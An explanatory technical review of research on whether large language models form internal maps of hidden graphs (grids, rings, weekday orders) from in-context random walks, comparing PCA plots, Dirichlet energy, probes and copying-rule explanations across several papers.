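# Do large language models build world models from context? Evidence from grid and cylinder walks

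## The graph tracing task and how the model's representations are measured

Researchers use in-context graph tracing to study what large language models learn from a prompt. A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. In this task, the prompt is a long list of ordinary words whose order follows a hidden map, and a correct continuation is any word that the map allows. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced the task in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"). They found that with a long enough list, the model predicts allowed words and its internal activity takes on the shape of the map. Others have since reproduced both findings, but they disagree about what produces the shape and whether it amounts to a world model, which is roughly an internal stand-in for the situation behind a text.

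### A walk on a hidden grid

The standard version places sixteen unrelated words at random on a 4×4 grid. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, reproduced the experiment with prompts that begin like "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The following placement of the words would fit that opening.

```
apple    bird     milk     sand
house    car      box      sun
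mango    rock     opera    plane
code     phone    egg      math
```

Two words are neighbours if they are next to each other in a row or column. A random walk starts somewhere on the grid and at each step moves to one of the current word's neighbours, each with equal probability. The prompt is the list of words the walk visits, 1,400 in Arditi's experiments. It contains no coordinates and does not mention a grid. In this placement, "opera" can be followed by "box", "rock", "plane" or "egg".

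The model learned associations for all of these words in training, but because the words are placed on the grid at random, those associations don't indicate that "opera" is next to "egg". If the model's predictions come to match the grid, the information must have come from the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, meaning that the model's behaviour changes with the prompt while its trained weights stay fixed.

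The map is a graph whose nodes are the words and whose edges are the links between neighbours. A 4×4 grid has 24 edges. In the graph's adjacency matrix A, the entry Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise.

The words can also be arranged in other shapes. On a line, each word has two neighbours, except the words at the ends, which have one. Joining the ends makes a ring. Joining the left edge of a grid to its right edge makes a cylinder, so "apple" and "sand" above would become neighbours. Joining the top and bottom edges too makes a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Park and colleagues used square grids, rings and a hexagonal grid. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) used lines and grids of 16 or 25 words. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani,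 Kojima and colleagues, 2026) used five shapes, including a 4×4 torus.

Some prompts in this literature are not true walks. Park and colleagues built their ring prompts by drawing random pairs of neighbours and listing them one after another, and Lepori and colleagues did the same for lines. Only every second step in such a prompt is sure to follow an edge, because the end of one pair and the start of the next may be far apart.

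### What happens to a word inside the model

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of these experiments use only words that are a single token, so each node of the graph corresponds to one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in Park and colleagues' work, each token becomes a vector of 4,096 numbers that passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and "activation" here means its value at one layer and one position in the text.

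Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one position to another. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 in each layer. A head at the current word can take the activation at an earlier word, transform it, and add the result to the current word's residual stream. Without attention heads, the activation for "apple" would be the same wherever "apple" appeared, and it could carry no information about the graph.

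### Scoring the predictions

Rule-following accuracy is the total probability that the model gives to the neighbours of the current word:

accuracy at step t = Σ p(w | all words up to step t), summed over the neighbours w of the current word.

The blogger jackransome's *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* gives an example. Suppose the only neighbours of "apple" are "bird" and "house", as in the corner of the grid above. The accuracy at that step is 1 if the model gives each a probability of 0.5, and 0.3 if it gives 0.1 to "bird" and 0.2 to "house". *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) calls the same quantity the neighbor-hit probability.

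A model that knew the sixteen words on a 4×4 grid but nothing about their order could do no better than spread its probability evenly over them. It would score 18.8%, because each word has three neighbours on average and 3/16 is about 0.188. Early in the prompt the score can be lower, because the model's probabilities cover its whole vocabulary and most of that vocabulary is not on the grid. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses this full-vocabulary score on 3×3 and 4×4 grids and averages it over 200 trials, each with a new assignment of words to nodes, so one lucky placement has little effect on the average.

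High accuracy shows that the model avoids illegal steps, but not that it has learned all the legal ones. For example, a model that predicted "bird" with certainty after every "apple" would score a perfect 1 at that word, although "house" is just as valid.

### The copying rule

A model can also reach high accuracy with a simple rule: if word B followed word A earlier in the list, predict B when A comes again. The prompt above opens with "apple bird", so when the walk next reaches "apple", the rule predicts "bird". A walk moves only between neighbours, so any word predicted this way is a legal next step. Once the list contains both "apple bird" and "apple house", the rule can divide its probability between "bird" and "house".

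This procedure needs only a record of which word has followed which, so it would work as well on a cylinder or an irregular graph as on a grid. Unlike a reader with a map, it cannot predict what follows a word on that word's first appearance. It also cannot infer that a step can be reversed. When the walk has just gone from "plane" to "opera", anyone who understood the links as two-way would know that "plane" is a legal next word, but the copying rule cannot predict it until the walk has gone from "opera" to "plane" at least once.

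Researchers knew before this task existed that language models contain attention heads that together carry out the copying rule, and Arditi argues that these heads are enough to explain the results. Park and colleagues had considered a simple version of the copying explanation, which they called the "memorization solution", and concluded that it did not fit their accuracy curves. Much of the evidence comes from the activations because the predictions alone do not settle the question.

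### From activations to a picture

Two occurrences of "apple" in the same prompt produce different activations, because attention heads have mixed in information from different preceding words. To get one vector per word, Park and colleagues collect the activations at a chosen layer wherever the word occurs in the last 50 positions of the context, and average them. This average is the word's mean token representation, written hᵢ for word i.

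Some of these averages rest on little data. A random walk on a 4×4 grid visits the middle more often than the edges, so a stretch of 50 words contains a central word about four times and a corner word about twice. Park and colleagues run one prompt from each starting node so that every word appears at least once. Arditi averages over the last 200 positions. jackransome averages over the last four occurrences of each word, so most averages use the same amount of data, and leaves out any word that has not yet appeared. Matsutani and colleagues average over the entire walk, but their walks are only 48 to 80 words long. Differences between papers' plots may therefore be partly due to how each paper averages.

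Sixteen points in 4,096 dimensions cannot be plotted directly, so principal component analysis (PCA) is used to reduce them to two. PCA finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that holds most of the remaining spread, and so on. The first two directions become the axes of the plot. PCA receives no information about the graph, so any grid that appears in the plot was not fitted to the graph. The plot leaves out the spread in all other directions, which may be large, so two points that look close may be far apart. Park and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add a numerical measure.

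### Dirichlet energy, with a four-word example

That measure is the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the representations of neighbouring words:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

The factor Aᵢⱼ removes every pair that is not linked, and the double sum counts each edge twice, once in each direction. E is small when neighbours in the graph have activations that are close together.

For example, suppose four words, a, b, c and d, form a ring with edges a–b, b–c, c–d and d–a, and their representations sit on the corners of a square with sides of length 1. If the words go round the square in the order of the ring, every edge of the graph is a side of the square and has squared length 1. Counting each of the four edges twice gives E = 8.

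Swapping b and c leaves the edges b–c and d–a along sides but turns a–b and c–d into diagonals, each with squared length 2. The sum over edges is now 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6, and counting both directions gives E = 12. The energy has risen by half, although the four points are the same and only their labels have changed.

E on its own has two defects. It depends on scale, since halving every vector cuts E to a quarter without changing the arrangement. It also reaches its minimum of zero when all words share the same representation, even though such a representation contains nothing about the graph. Park and colleagues point out that their PCA plots show distinct points, which rules out this case. They also recompute E after centring the representations and dividing by their standard deviation, and get similar but noisier curves.

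Lepori and colleagues deal with scale by dividing E by the same sum taken over all pairs of words, linked or not:

normalised E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Matsutani and colleagues use this form too. In the square, the squared lengths of the four sides and two diagonals add up to 4 + 4 = 8, or 16 with both directions. The correct order therefore scores 8/16 = 0.50 and the swapped order 12/16 = 0.75. When all points coincide, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined, so a collapsed representation no longer gets a perfect score.

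A normalised energy is hard to interpret without a baseline. If all the words are equally far from one another, as random vectors in thousands of dimensions nearly are, every pair contributes the same amount and the ratio is the number of edges divided by the number of pairs. For the four-word ring that is 4/6, or 0.67, between the values for the correct order and the swapped one. A 5×5 grid has 40 edges and 300 pairs, so its baseline is about 0.13. For a given number of words, graphs with more edges have higher baselines, and an even spread of probability also gives a higher accuracy on them. The figures for sixteen words are as follows.

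| Shape (16 words) | Edges | Accuracy of an even spread over the words | Normalised energy of equidistant points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 15 | 11.7% | 0.125 |
| Ring | 16 | 12.5% | 0.133 |
| 4×4 grid | 24 | 18.8% | 0.200 |
| 4×4 cylinder | 28 | 21.9% | 0.233 |
| 4×4 torus | 32 | 25.0% | 0.267 |

An energy of 0.15 would thus indicate structure on a grid and no structure on a ring. Lepori and colleagues plot a late layer of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on a 5×5 grid, where the normalised energy lies between roughly 0.075 and 0.09. That is well below the baseline of 0.13 but far above 0.016, the value for points that form an exact flat 5×5 grid. One would expect an intermediate value if the vectors reflect the grid but also differ from word to word in many ways unrelated to it.

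Values from different papers must be converted to a common scale before they are compared. Kowalyshyn and colleagues count each edge once and divide by a different total, in which each word's squared distance from the centre is multiplied by the word's number of neighbours. On their scale, the correct square scores 1.0 and the swapped one 1.5. For a ring of sixteen words, 0.80 on their scale corresponds to 0.10 on that of Lepori and colleagues.

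Even after normalisation, a low score can come from a crude arrangement. Suppose the activations put every word in the left half of a 4×4 grid at one point and every word in the right half at another. Only four edges connect the halves, compared with 64 pairs of words on opposite sides, so the normalised energy is 4/64, or about 0.06. That is far below the baseline of 0.20, yet the activations would encode only which half of the grid each word is in.

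### Distance correlation and linear probes

Distance correlation is harder to satisfy with a crude split because it includes far-apart words as well as neighbours. For every pair of words, Lepori and colleagues compute the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the two representations and the Manhattan distance on the grid, which is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between the words. They define distance correlation as the ordinary correlation between these two sets of distances. In the four-word example, the correlation over the six pairs is 1 for the correct order and −0.5 for the swapped order.

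A linear probe takes a different approach: researchers train it to find the graph. Matsutani and colleagues multiply each representation h by a matrix W that reduces it to a few coordinates z. They then estimate the probability that words u and v are neighbours as

p = σ(β − ‖zᵤ − zᵥ‖²)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a threshold that they fit together with W. If β is 1.5 and the four words sit in the right order on the unit square, a pair along a side gets σ(0.5), about 0.62, and a pair across a diagonal gets σ(−0.5), about 0.38. The probe has two coordinates for flat grids and four for the torus, whose two circular directions need two coordinates each.

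They fit the probe on 500 examples and report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen pair of neighbours gets a higher score than a randomly chosen pair of non-neighbours. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. When they replaced the activations with random numbers, the AUROC was around 0.5, so the probe's training alone does not produce a high result. But because the probe is trained, it can pick out a faint pattern that PCA might miss, in a few directions among thousands, even if that pattern has no influence on the model's output.

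### Three claims to keep apart

People use the same plots to support claims of very different strength, which obscures how much they disagree about graph tracing.

The weakest claim is that an observer can read the graph from the activations. PCA plots, normalised energy, distance correlation and probes all test this directly.

The claim that the model's predictions depend on the arrangement is stronger, and it needs more evidence than a rise in accuracy alongside a fall in energy. The copying rule could raise the accuracy by itself while the arrangement formed as a side effect. Researchers can get better evidence by changing the activations while the model runs, for instance by moving the representation of "apple" to where "opera" lies, and checking whether the predicted words change to match. They also need to make changes of similar size in unrelated directions for comparison, because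 almost any large disturbance will harm a model's output.

A still stronger claim is that the model can use the arrangement for a new task. Lepori and colleagues test this with what they call adaptive world modelling. After the walk, the prompt gives a few pairs of words that follow a rule, such as two steps to the right. On the grid above, these could be "apple" to "milk" and "house" to "box", and the model would have to complete "bird" with "sand". Words two steps apart never follow each other in a walk on this grid, so the model can't get the answer by recalling an earlier step.

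Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert in a given context if an observer can decode it but it doesn't affect the model's response, and deployable if it does. It is flexibly deployable if it also works in contexts other than the one that produced it. An arrangement could well guide the choice of the next word during a walk but not help once the prompt switches to a different rule. Matsutani and colleagues similarly distinguish between constructing a representation and using it for prediction.

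## The arrangement of activations on grids, rings and hexagonal lattices

The first evidence that an observer can read a hidden graph from a model's activations came from PCA plots of Llama-3.1-8B. Park and colleagues gave the model 200, 400 and 1,400 words of a random walk on a 4×4 grid, and plotted the sixteen mean token representations after layer 26 for each length. The points resemble the grid more as the walk gets longer, and at 1,400 words the grid is clearly visible, with some distortion.

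The ring has ten words, which appear in the prompt as neighbouring pairs such as "apple banana" and "orange onion". All ten words name fruit or vegetables, so they are more closely related than the words on the grid, but their order on the ring is unrelated to their meaning. Plots of activations in layers 1, 6, 16 and 26 after 100 and 400 tokens show the ring emerging with more context. The third shape is a hexagonal lattice, a honeycomb of thirty words. For all three shapes, the Dirichlet energy in layers 18 and 30 falls as the prompt grows but never reaches zero.

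### Early layers and uneven grids

In layer 6, "apple" and "orange" lie close together, as their everyday meanings would suggest. By layer 26 they are on nearly opposite sides of the plot, matching their places on the ring. A longer prompt makes this separation clearer. Park and colleagues describe this as the context overriding what the model learned in training.

The vector that enters the first layer depends only on the word, so any closeness between words there comes from training. Attention heads add information about the graph in later layers. In the grid plots, the points spread out to about 0.6 on either side of the centre in layer 0 and to about 15 in layer 30. Activations tend to grow with depth on any text, so the graph does not account for all of that increase. But the increase shows that late layers can outweigh an early difference between two words without erasing it, so "overriding"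 may be too strong a word.

The grid in the plots is wider in the middle than at the edges. Park and colleagues attribute this to the walk visiting the middle more often.

How often the walk visits each word may not fully explain the stretched middle, because the shape of the graph would stretch it anyway. The spectral embedding of a 4×4 grid, which is its smoothest two-dimensional drawing, puts the four columns at −0.92, −0.38, 0.38 and 0.92, so the middle gap is about 1.4 times as wide as the outer ones. This calculation uses only the graph's edges, not how often a walk visits each word. Testing a walk that visits all sixteen words equally often would distinguish the two explanations.

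The spectral embedding also provides a standard for judging the plots. Park and colleagues measured its cosine similarity to the first two principal components, ignoring the sign, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Shape | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.950 | 0.954 |
| Ring | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| Hexagonal lattice | 0.745 | 0.755 |

The square of this number is the share of a component's variation that the ideal coordinate accounts for. That share is about 90% for the grid but only about 56% for the hexagonal lattice, which is a much looser match. A later section uses the mathematics of PCA to explain why the components should resemble the spectral embedding.

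Park and colleagues compare their findings with neuroscience experiments in which people view images ordered by a random walk on a graph. Brain scans show a structured representation of the graph in the hippocampal–entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory and navigation. The outcomes are similar, but the brain and the language model may reach them in different ways.

### Replications in other models

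Park and colleagues repeated the experiments with Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and found similar results for all three shapes. They plotted the grids and honeycombs from each model's last layer, but chose a particular layer for each ring, such as layer 10 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Llama-3.2-1B, the ring appears in the second and third principal components, so it is not the largest source of variation in that model's activations. Choosing among many layers and pairs of components makes it easier to find a ring-like picture by chance, especially with only ten points. Measures such as Dirichlet energy at a fixed layer are a useful check against such chance findings.

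Two independent replications, by Arditi and jackransome, recovered the graph from the original model, Llama-3.1-8B. In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi obtained a clear grid at layer 26 after 1,400 words.

Lepori and colleagues extended the work to three sizes of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and to OLMo 2 with 13 billion. They used normalised energy and distance correlation instead of pictures. In Gemma 3 27B, on a line of 25 words, the energy ranges from about 0.078 down to about 0.06, compared with 0.08 for equidistant points. The distance correlation ranges from about 0.15 to 0.45. The line affects the activations, but the distances between them mostly reflect other things.

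The arrangement does not always improve with more context. On a line of 16 words, OLMo 2 forms it quickly, with a distance correlation of up to about 0.4, but loses it much later in the prompt. Even at its best, this arrangement is weak, with a normalised energy of about 0.11 against 0.125 for equidistant points. Gemma 3 4B on a 5×5 grid also behaves less regularly than the larger models, although its distance correlation still rises over the prompt. Some of the irregularity may come from the averaging. A window of 50 steps on a 5×5 grid contains any given corner word only 1.25 times on average, so the mean for that word is often based on a single activation.

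The format of the prompt may affect the decline. For OLMo 2 on the 16-word line, the distance correlation peaked at a context length of 150 when Lepori and colleagues placed the word list at the start of the model's own reply, and at 1,400 when they placed it in the user's message. These figures suggest that length alone is not responsible. They don't prove that the collapse disappears in the second format, because the position of a peak doesn't show how steeply the curve falls afterwards. Lepori and colleagues note the variation between models and shapes but don't trace its cause.

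### What the averages leave out

Each point in these plots is an average, and the individual activations can look quite different. Arditi projected each of the last 200 activations of a grid walk onto the plane of the averages. When "math" followed "plane", its activation tended to lie between the averages for the two words, and the same was true when it followed "egg". The activations for "math" form a separate cluster for each preceding word, and averaging over these clusters produces the tidy grid.

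The plots also do not show what produced the arrangement. Arditi started with sixteen random vectors, added to each one the average of its neighbours' vectors, and found that a PCA plot of the results showed a clear grid, even though the calculation involved no prediction or learning. A grid in the plot is good evidence that the activations contain information about which words are neighbours, but either a simple mixing process or an elaborate inference about the whole graph could have produced it.

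Correlations also do not show that the model's output depends on the arrangement, even when the score improves. However, Park and colleagues moved activations along the first few components and found a partial effect on the predictions, as a later section describes.

PCA also orders components by variance, which may not match how much they affect the model's next-word prediction. This matters most when the words already have a strong arrangement of their own.

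### Weekdays on a scrambled ring

Engels and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. Park and colleagues placed the days around a ring in a different order and gave Llama-3.1-8B random pairs of neighbours from it. The new order could be, for example, Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday.

After layer 21, the first two principal components still show the calendar circle. Lines between the new neighbours cut across it and form a star. In the third and fourth components, the same lines form a ring in the new order.

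Seven vectors, one for each day, can form both circles at once. If the days are numbered d = 0 to 6 from Monday, the calendar circle has coordinates cos(2πd/7) and sin(2πd/7). The example ring has coordinates cos(6πd/7) and sin(6πd/7), which place Wednesday next to Monday. Across the seven days, each coordinate of the calendar circle is uncorrelated with each coordinate of the example ring, so a model can add the example ring without disturbing the calendar circle.

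The two circles lie in separate directions, so a single score for the whole space can hide the new one. Suppose the calendar circle has twice the radius of the new ring and nothing else distinguishes the days. The normalised energy, measured against the new order, is then 0.11 in the plane of the new ring, 0.35 in the plane of the calendar circle, and 0.30 for both together. The combined value is close to the 0.33 of equidistant points, although the new ring is perfect. Park and colleagues calculated the energy separately for each pair of components and found that it decreases in components 3 and 4. Their plot covers only short contexts, up to a few dozen words.

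The model's predictions change over a longer stretch of context. At first they follow the calendar, but that tendency drops quickly and then fades slowly as the model begins to predict neighbours on the new ring. With enough context it predicts them well, even though the calendar circle still has the larger spread at layer 21. Park and colleagues say that the new structure is present but does not dominate. That is true of the spread, but the predictions follow the new ring's order. They may instead come from the copying rule and depend on neither circle.

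Kowalyshyn and colleagues found a similar coexistence when they mixed walks on two graphs in one prompt. At intermediate proportions, both graphs appear in the activations, in directions at right angles to each other. The researchers consider this hard to reconcile with purely local copying.

### When the prompt states a new order

By contrast, David and Fomin (2026), of the company Zenity, report in *Context Is King* that a new order of weekdays can displace the calendar order almost completely. Their preprint covers eight instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Instead of a walk, each prompt contains a "redefined calendar" with the days in a scrambled order, a statement that the normal order does not apply, and a question about one of the days.

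David and Fomin read the activation at the last token of the prompt, three-quarters of the way through the network, and average it over 36 questions for each day. They subtract the overall mean and compare the distances between the seven averages with distances around a ring. Their score is a rank correlation, so 1 means the two sets of distances have the same order and 0 means no relation. They calculate the score for both the stated order of the days and the usual order.

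| Model | Stated order, days | Stated order, months | Usual order, days | Usual order, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-E2B | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.06 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-E4B | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-12B | 0.81 | 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-31B | 0.87 | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Qwen-4B | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-9B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Qwen-27B | 0.67 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.12 |

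David and Fomin conclude that the stated order dominates only in capable models. The table roughly supports this within each model family. Across families, size is a poor guide, because the smallest Gemma does nearly as well on days as Qwen-27B. Qwen-9B follows calendar order for days but the stated order for months. Llama-3.1-8B scores only 0.08 for the stated order.

The results for months need caution because the averages would form a ring even if the last activation contained only the coming answer. The questions ask which month comes one to six steps later, so two months that are adjacent in the stated order share five of their six answers, while two opposite months share none. Days don't have this problem, because the six answers for any day are the other six days, and every pair of days shares five of them. David and Fomin also tried prompts that only mention a day or tell a short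 story. With these prompts, the stated order still scored higher than the usual one, by about 0.5 in Gemma-31B and 0.4 in Qwen-27B.

The tests also covered two-dimensional layouts. One used a 3×3 block of keyboard letters (Q, W, E above A, S, D above Z, X, C), which Qwen-27B already arranges somewhat like a keyboard, with a score of 0.53. After a prompt redefined which letters were to the right of or below others, the new layout scored 0.78 and the keyboard layout 0.09. In Gemma-31B, the new layout scored 0.42 and the keyboard layout 0.02. A 3×3 grid of everyday nouns, which have no existing layout to displace, scored 0.43 in Gemma-31B. This is evidence for a grid, but it is much weaker than the evidence for a ring of weekdays in the same model.

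To test whether the model uses the stated order, David and Fomin replaced the activation of the day in the question with that of another day. In all 84 trials, Gemma-31B then answered with the other day's successor, following the stated order when the prompt redefined the calendar and the usual order when it did not. They call this a computation rather than a lookup. The result rules out a fixed table in the weights, but the prompt gives the sequence of days, so the copying rule could supply the successor. Without step-by-step reasoning, Gemma-31B correctly answered all the one-step questions but only 57% of those that asked for one to six steps. David and Fomin acknowledge that their test doesn't show whether the ring-shaped arrangement carries the information.

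Much of the apparent conflict with the earlier weekday result arises because the two teams read the activations at different points in the text. Park and colleagues average them at the day words. When David and Fomin followed Gemma-31B through the question, the activation at the day word had the calendar order, and the stated order became dominant only towards the end of the sentence. Both papers therefore find the calendar order stronger at the day word. The choice between PCA and a correlation matters less, because David and Fomin's correlation uses the full space, and a large calendar circle at the last token would have given the calendar order a high score.

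The prompts could also contribute, because explicitly stating that the usual order no longer applies is a stronger instruction than listing pairs. Neither paper includes the other's kind of prompt. Differences between models are harder to judge. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model in both papers, forms the new ring from pairs but hardly at all from a stated rule, although Park and colleagues used the base version and David and Fomin used the instruction-tuned one. It would help to separate these influences if Gemma-31B were given pairs from a scrambled week and its activations were read both at the day words and at the end of the prompt.

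## How much context is needed, and how this changes with graph size and shape

Arditi found that Llama-3.1-8B gives about 90% of its probability to legal next words after roughly 1,000 words of a random walk on a 4×4 grid. With 1,500-word prompts, jackransome got 89%, compared with 18.8% if the probability were spread evenly over the grid's 16 words. About a tenth of the probability still goes elsewhere at 1,000 words, although the walk has by then crossed each link about 21 times in each direction.

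### A slow phase and a fast phase

Park and colleagues plotted accuracy and Dirichlet energy against context length for their three graph shapes. Accuracy improves slowly at first and then climbs steeply. The energy reaches its minimum shortly before the steep climb, and the same order appears in the other four models they tested. They infer that the model learns the structure of the data before it can make valid predictions, and that the reorganised activations allow it to perform well.

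That energy falls before accuracy rises is weak evidence that the first causes the second. Both could depend on how many transitions the model has read, with accuracy needing more of them. Much of the fall in energy may also come from a change that all sixteen words share. For Llama-3.1-8B on the grid, the plotted energy falls from about 0.05 to 0.01, but after Park and colleagues centre the vectors and divide by their standard deviation, it ranges only from about 0.13 to 0.09.

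The fast phase begins at the transition point, where two joined straight lines fitted to the accuracy curve meet. The fit uses a logarithmic scale for context length. The transition point is 25.6 examples for the 16-word grid and 12.9 for the ten-word ring. An example on the grid is presumably one word of the walk, but the ring prompts list pairs, so the 12.9 could count either words or pairs.

The PCA plots still become clearer between 200 and 1,400 words, which is later than the accuracy and energy results would suggest. Accuracy starts to climb after about 26 words, and the energy reaches its minimum before that. A low energy evidently does not require a well-formed grid.

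Arditi also points out that the attention heads that mix in the preceding word are active from the start of the prompt, so if mixing produces the grid, it should appear sooner. A shortage of samples probably doesn't fully explain the delay. Park and colleagues use sixteen prompts for each average, so a window of 50 words gives 800 activations, or about 17 for each of the 48 possible transitions. That should be plenty for simple averaging to reveal the grid even in a short prompt.

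### What perfect copying would predict

Park and colleagues compared their accuracy curves with the "memorization solution". This rule scores 1 if the current word has appeared earlier in the context and 0 if it has not. They treat the context as l independent draws from n equally likely words, so the chance that a given word has appeared is

p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

For a 25-word grid and 100 words of context, (24/25)¹⁰⁰ is about 0.017, so p is about 0.98. The researchers also tried a stricter rule that requires two earlier appearances, which gives 0.91 at the same length.

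Neither curve matched Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a 25-word grid or a 50-word ring. On honeycombs of 48 to 286 words, the model's accuracy was generally below both curves. Park and colleagues conclude that the model is probably doing something more interesting than copying.

However, the model fell below the curves, which weakens that conclusion. A model above the one-appearance curve would sometimes predict legal steps from words that had not appeared before, which the copying rule cannot do. Falling below the curves rules out perfect recall after one or two appearances, but a model that copies imperfectly would also fall below them, because it would miss some steps it could have copied.

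If each earlier appearance of a word has only a 10% chance of leading to a successful copy, independently of the others, the accuracy is 1 − (1 − 0.1/n)ˡ. The last column of the table shows this accuracy for 25 words.

| Words of context | One appearance, perfect recall | Two appearances, perfect recall | One appearance, 10% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
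| 25 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The 10% is an illustration, not an estimate of how well Llama copies. On a logarithmic axis, it moves the one-appearance curve to the right by a factor of ten. Park and colleagues did not test rules of this kind, and a good fit would not prove much, because a copying rule with an adjustable recall rate could match many rising curves. Switching off the heads that do the copying is a more direct test, which a later section covers.

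Park and colleagues describe the change in the model's accuracy as abrupt and even discontinuous. The two-appearance rule involves no sudden discovery, but its score in the table also rises slowly and then quickly when plotted against context length on a logarithmic axis. Doubling the context from 6 to 12 words raises the score by only 0.06, while doubling it from 25 to 50 raises it by 0.34. Fitting two straight lines to these scores would produce a transition point, because such a fit always produces one.

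### Real walks are not independent draws

The formula treats each word in the context as an independent draw, but in a walk each word depends on the one before. On a 4×4 grid, a walk that can step straight back returns to the word it left two steps earlier about one time in three. When it does, the third word already has a successor in the context that can be copied. The formula gives only a 12% chance that a word has appeared among the first two, so it understates how soon copying becomes possible.

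If the walk cannot step straight back, the formula's estimate is too high rather than too low. The shortest loop on a grid has four steps, so the first four words are always different, and the copying rule has no repeated word it can use until the fifth. Yet the formula gives 23% for a context of four words.

It is unclear which case applies to the original curves. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) exclude immediate backtracking in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* and say that Park and colleagues did the same. They say this helps models learn the structure. But Park and colleagues mention only a random walk, and Arditi's reproduction picks uniformly among all neighbours, including the word the walk just came from.

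*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* avoids the problem by checking, for each position in its 3×3 and 4×4 grid walks, whether the current word has already started a step at least once, or at least twice. It uses the share of positions that pass as the reference curve. This measures exactly when the copying rule has something to copy, whatever kind of walk produced the prompt. Park and colleagues' curves would be easier to interpret beside a similar reference.

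The same paper warns that these references are not upper bounds on graph learning. The scoring rule counts any legal neighbour as correct, and because every link works in both directions, the word just before the current one is always a legal neighbour. A model that always predicted that previous word would score a perfect 1 from the second word onwards, without learning anything about the rest of the graph.

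The low accuracy at the start therefore also shows that Llama does not initially treat steps as reversible. If the walks exclude backtracking, they give no evidence of reversibility, because the previous word never comes next, although the score would still count that word as correct.

### Larger graphs need longer prompts

Park and colleagues repeated the accuracy measurements on square grids of 16 to 361 words, rings of 10 to 1,000 words and honeycombs of 48 to 286 words. The transition point occurs at longer contexts in larger graphs. On grids and honeycombs, it is proportional to the size of the graph raised to a fixed exponent (a power law).

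Park and colleagues define graph size inconsistently. They state the power law in terms of m, which they call the number of nodes, but they also describe the graph as an m × m grid, which has m² nodes. Either definition gives a power law, but the exponent for the side length is twice the exponent for the number of nodes. They more likely mean the number of nodes, because their plots label each curve with that number. They do not state the exponent in the text.

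Copying predicts that the context needed for a given accuracy grows with an exponent of 1 in the number of words, n, or 2 in the side of the grid. When n is large, the baseline is close to 1 − e^(−l/n), where l is the context length. It therefore depends only on l/n, and doubling the number of words doubles the context needed. The same holds for copying with a fixed recall rate. An exponent in n well away from 1 would mean that a model copies less or more reliably as the graph grows, or that it is doing something other than copying.

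The two transition points quoted above come to about 1.6 examples per word on the grid and 1.3 on the ring. Because the shapes and the sampling also differ, comparing these figures can't isolate the effect of size.

Results on a 6×6 grid agree with the general pattern. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) compares the logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities) of neighbours and non-neighbours. After a short context the two groups have similar logits, so the model's predictions don't yet reflect the structure of the 36-word graph. The gap between the groups widens as the context gets longer.

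The amount of context needed also depends on what one measures, so a threshold for accuracy does not apply to the arrangement. Matsutani and colleagues' trained probe can detect which words are adjacent from walks of only 48 to 80 words, long before a grid would be clear in a PCA plot. More context does not always improve the arrangement, which degraded later in the prompt in some of Lepori and colleagues' tests.

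### The percolation analogy

Park and colleagues suggest that percolation might explain the bend in the accuracy curves. Percolation theory studies how clusters form as a network fills in. In bond percolation, the network starts with no edges and gains them at random, forming only small clusters at first. On a very large square grid, a cluster spanning the grid appears once about half of the edges are in place. At that point the largest cluster suddenly starts growing much faster, though its size does not jump. Physicists call this a second-order phase transition.

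Dirichlet energy provides the connection to language models. Suppose a model has learned two groups of words but no link between them. If all the words in one group share one value and all the words in the other share a different value, the energy is zero, because no known link joins words with different values. The lowest-energy arrangement then shows only which group each word belongs to, so a PCA plot would not show a grid. Once a link joins the groups, this arrangement no longer has zero energy, and the plot can start to reflect where words lie within the larger cluster. Park and colleagues propose that the transition point comes when such a cluster forms.

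They call the analogy loose. Their graphs are small, so boundaries and other finite-size effects may distort the results. They say a proper test of any scaling theory would need graphs whose sizes differ by at least a factor of 100. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* uses percolation to predict when an ability appears as a model trains on a formal language. Its mathematics is a useful precedent, but it studies changes to a model's weights, which stay fixed during graph tracing.

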